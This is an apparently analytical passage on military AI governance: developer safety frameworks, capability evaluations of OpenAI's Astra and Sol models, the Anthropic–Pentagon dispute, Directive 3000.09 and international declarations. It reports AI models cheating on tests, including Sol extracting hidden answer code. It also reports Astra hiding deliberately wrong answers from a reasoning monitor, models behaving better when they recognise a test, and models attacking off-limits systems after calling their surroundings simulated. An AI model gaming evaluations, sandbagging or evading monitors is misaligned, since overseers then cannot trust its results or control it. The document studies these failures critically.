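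A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer mistakes in total. Suppose crews make mistakes in 1% of attacks and autonomous munitions in 0.5%. If cheap munitions let an army make 1,000 attacks where it would have made 100 with crews, it makes five mistakes instead of one. The munitions' mistakes may also come all at once, because every copy runs the same software, while crews differ more even with the same training. A fair comparison therefore needs the number of attacks and the worst single day as well as the average rate.

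## Capability evaluations and the safety rules built on them

Testers can fly a radar-hunting munition to check each of its limits because they know what it is for. Developers of a general-purpose AI model don't know how it will be used, since one customer may write software with it and another may summarise intelligence reports. So they test for a few very dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Several developers have published rules, called safety frameworks, that set out which test results require safeguards or a halt.

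### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get it to perform. The model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, need separate tests, as do safeguards such as refusals, monitors and restricted access. The risk in a given use depends on all three, and on what the model controls, who checks its output and how much harm a mistake would do.

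OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's accompanying safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Finding | Test | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Break into 22 programs resembling ones that OpenAI uses internally | 10 broken | 1 broken |
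| Propensity | Solve very hard hacking tasks with a vulnerable but off-limits system within reach | No attempts on the off-limits system | Attempts in 56% of tests |
| Safeguards | Refuse requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, worded to get around refusals | 91.5% refused | 59% refused |
| Risk in a given use | None of the above | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |

Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into computers and, in these tests, much less likely to do so without permission. Neither result would help an officer decide whether to let Astra draft a list of options in a crisis.

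Developers had good reason to start with capability, because a model that can't design a weapon won't design one, whatever its tendencies and however weak its safeguards. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, concentrated on capability in its evaluation of Sol for much the same reason, but it expects a model's tendencies to matter more as capabilities improve. Once a model is capable of something dangerous, its safety depends on the factors in the other rows of the table.

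### The form of a rule

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize that risk during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

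One of the tests for High biological capability consists of 322 questions about virus experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, tried its questions on 36 virologists. Astra scored 56 per cent, above OpenAI's threshold of 31 per cent, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

When a model scores above the threshold, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the score with other evidence and decides whether the model has reached High. The score alone does not trigger any action. The group then judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, overseen by a board committee. Outsiders may run tests or give opinions, but the framework gives them no power to decide.

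### When a test reaches its ceiling

METR expresses capability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

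METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures. Scored this way, Sol had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (the latter is more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

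Suppose, for example, that a test includes ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours, and the model solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent (two out of four) if testers discard the tasks on which it cheated. The same results therefore put the time horizon below, above or exactly at 20 hours, depending on how testers treat cheating.

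METR still concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was probably right, but it was no longer a measurement, and the test scores came from OpenAI, whose model METR was evaluating.

Some of OpenAI's own tests can no longer measure further improvement either. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Its memory of flaws in its training data may have helped. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and retired two older cybersecurity tests as too easy.

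An easy test can still trigger a rule if the rule's threshold is below the test's maximum score. But the test can't show how far past the threshold a model is, or whether the model has passed the next one too. Developers therefore need a harder test ready before each new model, and they must set its threshold with little experience of using it.

### When the model recognises the test

People behave better when they know an examiner is watching, and a model may do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a rule in one of every 50 situations it takes to be real and never in one it takes to be a test. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 trials as tests, testers should expect two breaches, both from the other 100 trials. They would estimate a breach rate of 1 in 500, a tenth of the true rate.

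OpenAI looked for this effect by replaying 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of its runs, and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol, at least on this kind of work.

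The check catches recognition only when the model writes it down. OpenAI also told both models to give deliberately wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's wrong answers but less than 11 per cent of Astra's. Astra had been told to hide its wrong answers, and it didn't try to disguise them when the instructions mentioned only that someone was monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI still concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret.

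This makes it harder to interpret evaluations that find no misbehaviour. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't settle whether they have, because testers get too little access to the developer's internal systems.

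A model can also mistake reality for a test. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI and Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, both disclosed in 2026 that models under evaluation had reached real systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in Astra's system card that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. A model that breaks rules only when it believes its surroundings are simulated is therefore unsafe too.

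### Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Neither condition specifies a number of systems or defines "hardened".

OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took under 12 hours to find a way to take over the operating system from an ordinary user's account. Astra also solved 86 of 226 other challenges set by Irregular, an outside security company, but Irregular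 saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI applied the Critical label, but the wording would also have allowed it not to. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and a developer that wanted to avoid the label could have relied on Irregular's result.

Even a numerical threshold leaves the developer room for choice. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80 per cent, Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly but refused many others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, because the model might have been able to answer those questions, and this raised the score to 90 per cent. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for two of its new tests of Critical biological capability after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them as it learns more.

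The standard for safeguards is vaguer still. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the general approach to preventing misuse but calls it very unclear "what level of assurance would suffice". For example, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests, but the framework doesn't specify how many of the rest the other safeguards must stop.

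### When the developer changes the rule

In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This change has a serious argument behind it, since a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But a company with a comfortable lead can pause with less risk of losing it, and might do so without any pledge. The pledge mattered most when rivals were close behind, as they were when Anthropic withdrew it.

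OpenAI has also narrowed its rules. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that many of these problems need solutions across society and do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. It said it would handle them through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

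The same document lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards secretly, but two companies could still lower theirs gradually in response to each other. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

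### When the model or its tools change

A test result applies to one version of a model with particular tools and permissions. Permissions alone can make a large difference. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write code proving that a software flaw was exploitable. Under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems, it completed 92 per cent.

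New products can have a similar effect. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card to cover "dots", which are always-on agents that run on the model. Such an agent has far more time and opportunity to act than a model that answers one question.

OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when the company significantly changes how it deploys a model, or when an update makes the model unexpectedly more capable. It also treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people keep finding better ways to use the model. However, OpenAI can't assess in advance every tool that a customer may connect. If a ministry links a model to its own target database, only the ministry can test that combination.

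### Uses that no threshold covers

OpenAI's framework contains no threshold for choosing targets or advising on the use of nuclear weapons. Its "Nuclear and Radiological" category concerns helping someone build or obtain a weapon, and OpenAI lists it as a research subject, without High or Critical thresholds. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had in force in 2025 also concentrated on matters such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and set no threshold for targeting or launch advice.

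OpenAI's criteria for choosing its categories make this gap hard to close. One criterion is severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Errors by a program that recommends targets may kill dozens of people at a time without any single strike reaching that threshold. The strike on the school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, would fall well below it. A nuclear war caused by bad advice would far exceed it, but the framework also requires that the harm be impossible with the tools of 2021. False alarms nearly misled leaders long before 2021, so launch advice might well not meet that condition.

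Capability is also the wrong thing to measure for these uses. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, described earlier, the models never chose to withdraw. A more capable model with the same tendency could be a worse adviser, because it would argue more persuasively for the options it did offer.

Government institutes have so far concentrated on other dangers. When the US Commerce Department reorganised its AI institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks to evaluate. In Astra's system card, the British AISI reports on whether the model attacks forbidden targets, sabotages AI safety research or could evade monitoring. A model's ability to evade monitoring would matter to a military user, but none of the tests involved a military decision.

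### What happened with Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules had to stop until it did.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then the company had paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

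It is hard to tell whether this satisfied the framework, which required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI describes delaying "parts of" Astra's development and continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The company may have regarded those controls as the Critical standard, but *Path to Astra* lists the safeguards without stating a standard that an outsider could compare them with. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in its August statement it still described the revision as future work.

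OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Other users got a version that refuses such work, along with a monitor that can halt the model if it appears to exceed its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

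The monitor depends partly on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way than Sol. OpenAI released Astra anyway because most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which the company had told the model to evade. That judgement is defensible, but it means OpenAI placed more trust in Astra's good behaviour when one way of checking that behaviour had become less reliable.

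AISI's results give some reason for caution about that trust. OpenAI's own test, shown in the table above, had found no attempts to attack an off-limits system. AISI simulated a similar situation, with internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected a simulation, so the rate in real use may be lower. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

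### Evidence that the rules have an effect

These companies have accepted real burdens for safety. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, but it had already been planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach that level. It also classed Astra as High in biology as a precaution, although two of the three tests supporting that classification may have become too easy.

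In September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic delayed early training of new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

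The shelved release is probably the best of these examples, because OpenAI tested a tendency, disliked the result and gave up a product it had planned to sell. The pauses are weaker evidence for the written rules, since incidents prompted some of the pauses and the companies chose when to start and stop them.

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop a model. In August it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false before they were expected to pause the work. Under these targets, an hour could pass between detection and a pause, which is longer than Knight Capital took to lose its $460 million. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release. IT之家's summary describes a "control room" that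 can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the model, so each research project doesn't have to build its own. As with the munitions, the 35 seconds don't include the time someone needs to notice the problem.

### Why developers want to keep discretion

Automatic rules would sometimes respond to a faulty test. In one biology test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, and it was not supposed to know how many did. OpenAI found that some versions of Astra had inferred that there was only one, because a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". A company that had to halt whenever a score crossed a threshold would also have a strong incentive to choose tests that rarely produce high scores.

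Developers also argue that they learn as they go. A threshold written in 2023 may describe a danger that turns out to be minor and miss one that nobody had imagined. Strict safeguards can also do harm, for instance by keeping a hospital's security staff from finding a flaw before criminals do. If a company runs a model only on its own computers, it can withdraw the model if it notices clear misuse, which makes some mistakes easier to correct.

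InfoCom reports that OpenAI described its pause as costly and complained that it couldn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company wants common standards so that more careful laboratories don't fall behind their competitors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September the company had argued that international standards could provide shared definitions of good evidence and minimum levels of technical rigour.

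These are good reasons to let a developer interpret evidence, but weaker reasons to let it waive the consequences. The argument from competition is especially weak here because it supports a rule that binds every company at once.

### What would close the gap

Suppose a military command wants a language model to draft lists of options for its leaders in a crisis. A test tied to that use would run the exact version the command intends to install, with the same instructions and data, on realistic exercises. It would check, among other things, whether each list included the options of waiting and backing down.

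The command would set the threshold before seeing any results. For instance, it might allow the model to leave out these options in no more than one list in 100. By the rule of three, 300 exercises without an omission would be just enough to show that the model meets this threshold. If the model left the options out of four of the 300 lists, the command could not then raise the limit to one in 75. It would also have to repeat the test after every update.

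Evaluators from outside both the command and the developer would write the exercises and keep them secret. They would also need enough time and access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and AISI could not complete some of its monitoring tests. METR judged Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to block conclusions based on private information. METR changed none of its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

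Developers could adopt some of this for their general tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommended tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. The company also said it was still working towards safety cases, the structured arguments discussed earlier.

A common measure would be harder to agree on. OpenAI has proposed basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect models' gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Even an accurate figure would not show whether a model leaves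 "wait" off a list of options.

A sensible rule would let a developer or military command tighten a safeguard immediately but require an outside body's consent to loosen one. They could then still respond quickly to a new danger or a suspicious score. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have dropped its pause pledge on its own authority, and someone outside OpenAI would have had to agree that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would have.

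## Company terms, directives, statutes and declarations

Limits on military AI come from contracts, ministry directives, national laws and joint declarations. To judge how firmly a limit holds, it helps to ask who must comply with it, who can change it, who checks compliance and what follows a breach. The answers are more informative than the labels "binding" and "voluntary" that officials tend to use. The first two questions also explain why Anthropic could drop its pause pledge, which bound nobody else and which the company could change without anyone's consent.

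Suppose four documents each limit a loitering munition to one hour of searching. If the limit is in the manufacturer's contract, the manufacturer can refuse to supply an army that ignores it, but may never see the flight records. A ministry's directive binds every officer, but the minister can change one hour to ten with a signature. A statute binds the minister as well, and only the legislature can amend it. An international declaration commits the governments that endorse it, but usually nobody is responsible for checking that they comply. Still, a contract that gives the manufacturer the flight data and the right to claim a large penalty might restrain an army more than a statute that nobody enforces.

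### The dispute over Claude

By early 2026 American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude on classified systems. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

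Amodei held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to a Bloomberg article that NDTV republished. Hegseth held that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued on CNBC in November that weapons developers make up the department's supply chain, so a supplier whose terms forbid weapons development is a risk to that chain. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications". That restriction would be much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion and would affect much more of the military's ordinary work.

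After the refusal, President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, First Amendment Watch reports. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has assessed the figure.

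Hegseth relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts reached opposite results on them. One law defines such a risk by what an "adversary" might do to a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under this law was invalid and was also unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one.

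The government submitted evidence that Claude had refused questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law doesn't require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it does. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

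The Pentagon's concern about refusals is reasonable, since a commander can't plan around software that may refuse a task halfway through an operation. Officials who answer to voters also have a better claim than a company to decide how their country fights. These arguments clearly justify buying from another supplier, but it is less clear that they justify restricting other companies' use of Claude. The majority reasoned that a contractor could bring the same risk into the department's systems. But a published restriction is very different from sabotage, because a customer can read it before signing.

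On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided two days later, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case. The exclusion remains in force, but contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

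Anthropic's terms applied only to customers who accepted them, and the company would have found it hard to check what anyone did with Claude on a classified network. It could end its service if a customer breached the terms, but the customer turned out to be able to impose a heavier penalty on Anthropic. Under this arrangement, only Claude's refusal could stop a particular use, and the court counted such refusals as evidence of risk.

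Trump has since ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. He signed the memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. The requirement is sensible protection against an enemy who breaks into a supplier's computers, but it also means that a supplier's terms can't work as a stop condition. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although waivers of up to a year are allowed. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

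### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A contract that permits "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. The main American limits are in the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which sets conditions for developing such weapons but doesn't prohibit them. Lawfare points out that people inside and outside the department often mistake the directive for a ban.

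The directive requires designers to provide for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that its procedures are also meant to ensure that someone can stop an attack. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive also requires the testing and two senior reviews described earlier.

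The deputy secretary of defense can waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports. The weapon would still have to meet the design and testing requirements, but no senior panel would have confirmed that it did. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, summarises a provision that requires the secretary to tell the defence committees of Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. Congress could then object, but the provision gives it no power to block the weapon.

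Other armed forces rely on similar internal rules. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in a 2024 British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. In both cases, the organisation that wants the weapon also decides what "appropriate" means.

Officials can also revise a directive with little notice. The US Department of Homeland Security recently made a quiet change to its AI directive, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including a prohibition on a particular use, as long as the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons, but the prohibitions are closer to defaults because one official can lift them.

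### Doctrine, a deadline and a new command

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved an unannounced new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how military staffs choose and attack targets. Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, reported that it describes current systems as having a human in the loop and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The document also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

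These sentences come from a chapter about the future and do not approve any weapon. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Phalanx and Patriot can already fire in automatic mode without anyone's approval. The official's statement can be accurate only if those firings are not "critical" decisions, or if the systems' older software does not count as AI. Outsiders can't check this in the doctrine, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

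Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A revised directive could serve both aims, for instance by dropping duplicate paperwork while still requiring that operators be able to terminate an attack.

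Gallego objected a week later that the deadline left too little time to analyse the risks. He was particularly worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favoured a more modest update of the directive's terms.

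The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the directive without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine. The 2023 text is the latest version that outsiders can hold the department to.

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to buy and supply autonomous weapons faster. He argued that the Pentagon's procedures were not keeping up with changes in war, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The plan would bring operators and entrepreneurs together and move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

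Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires a statute, but if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The mission statement in the memo covers speed, scale and cost but, unsurprisingly for a body whose job is to supply drones, does not mention human judgement. Units that modify their drones every few weeks will make the directive's rule that significant changes need a fresh review much harder to follow.

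### What legislatures have done

US laws in this area mostly require the Pentagon to inform Congress. The defence act for 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, so their members should hear of a new version even if the public does not. The act for 2025 added yearly reports on the autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. It also set out the policy on nuclear weapons described earlier.

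A much stronger proposal came from the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026. Its draft defence act for 2027 would write the directive's review process into law and require human supervision, a means to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which largely follows a bill by two Democrats. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Several other Democratic bills would have gone further, for example on domestic surveillance.

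If the draft became law, a defense secretary could still add safeguards but could no longer remove the required ones without going back to Congress. The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, similar in purpose to the analyses that stock exchanges prepare after a trading halt. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The text was still a committee draft and would not bind anyone unless both houses passed it and the president signed it.

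Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. The preamble's reasons are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. Even so, it is odd that, once the oversight duties apply, the Act will require a way for someone to halt a program that sorts job applications but not a loitering munition.

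The word "exclusively" matters because many products have both civilian and military users. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force, the Act covers the police version. It also covers police use of surveillance software lent by an army. Manufacturers may not want to maintain two versions of a program, so the civilian rules may indirectly improve some military software. They won't affect a program that a company builds only for targeting.

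### Declarations between governments and companies

The United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to avoid automation bias, and test systems throughout their service. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is close to a stop condition. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. An early version called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that clause before issuing the final text.

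The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military AI in 2023. The organisers postponed the third from September 2025 to February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). That summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, among them Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but China and the United States did not. More countries, including the United States, had backed the 2024 summit's text.

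Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would appoint someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor could find that a company had ignored its own procedures, but would have no authority over an army that uses the company's model to pick targets.

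### Whether flexible rules adapt faster and reach further

Supporters of flexible rules argue that AI changes too quickly for treaties. A treaty may take years to negotiate and years more to amend, whereas a ministry can rewrite a directive in months. They also argue that states that would refuse a treaty may accept a declaration, and that practices adopted under it, such as legal reviews and testing, may later become law.

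The White House accord supports the claim that flexible rules can be adopted quickly, since six competing companies signed it within months of the summer's security incidents. The Pentagon's directive is a weaker example, because the Pentagon issued it in 2012 and made its first major revision only in 2023, after a decade in which machine learning had changed greatly. Flexible rules can change quickly when those in authority want them to, and in 2026 those in authority mostly wanted faster adoption of AI. A weapon's software may well need new test methods every year, but the requirement that someone can terminate its attack does not go out of date in the same way.

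The record on participation is mixed too. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were able to agree in a sentence that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is hard to imagine them signing a treaty on it that day. Russia and the United States both consented to the Geneva experts' non-binding report. But China and Russia have not joined the 2023 declaration, and the United States declined to sign at A Coruña although the text was not legally binding. The United States also stayed away from the first UN-organised meeting on military AI, in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered both voluntary pledges and a binding ban but reached no consensus. Russia opposed any binding measure.

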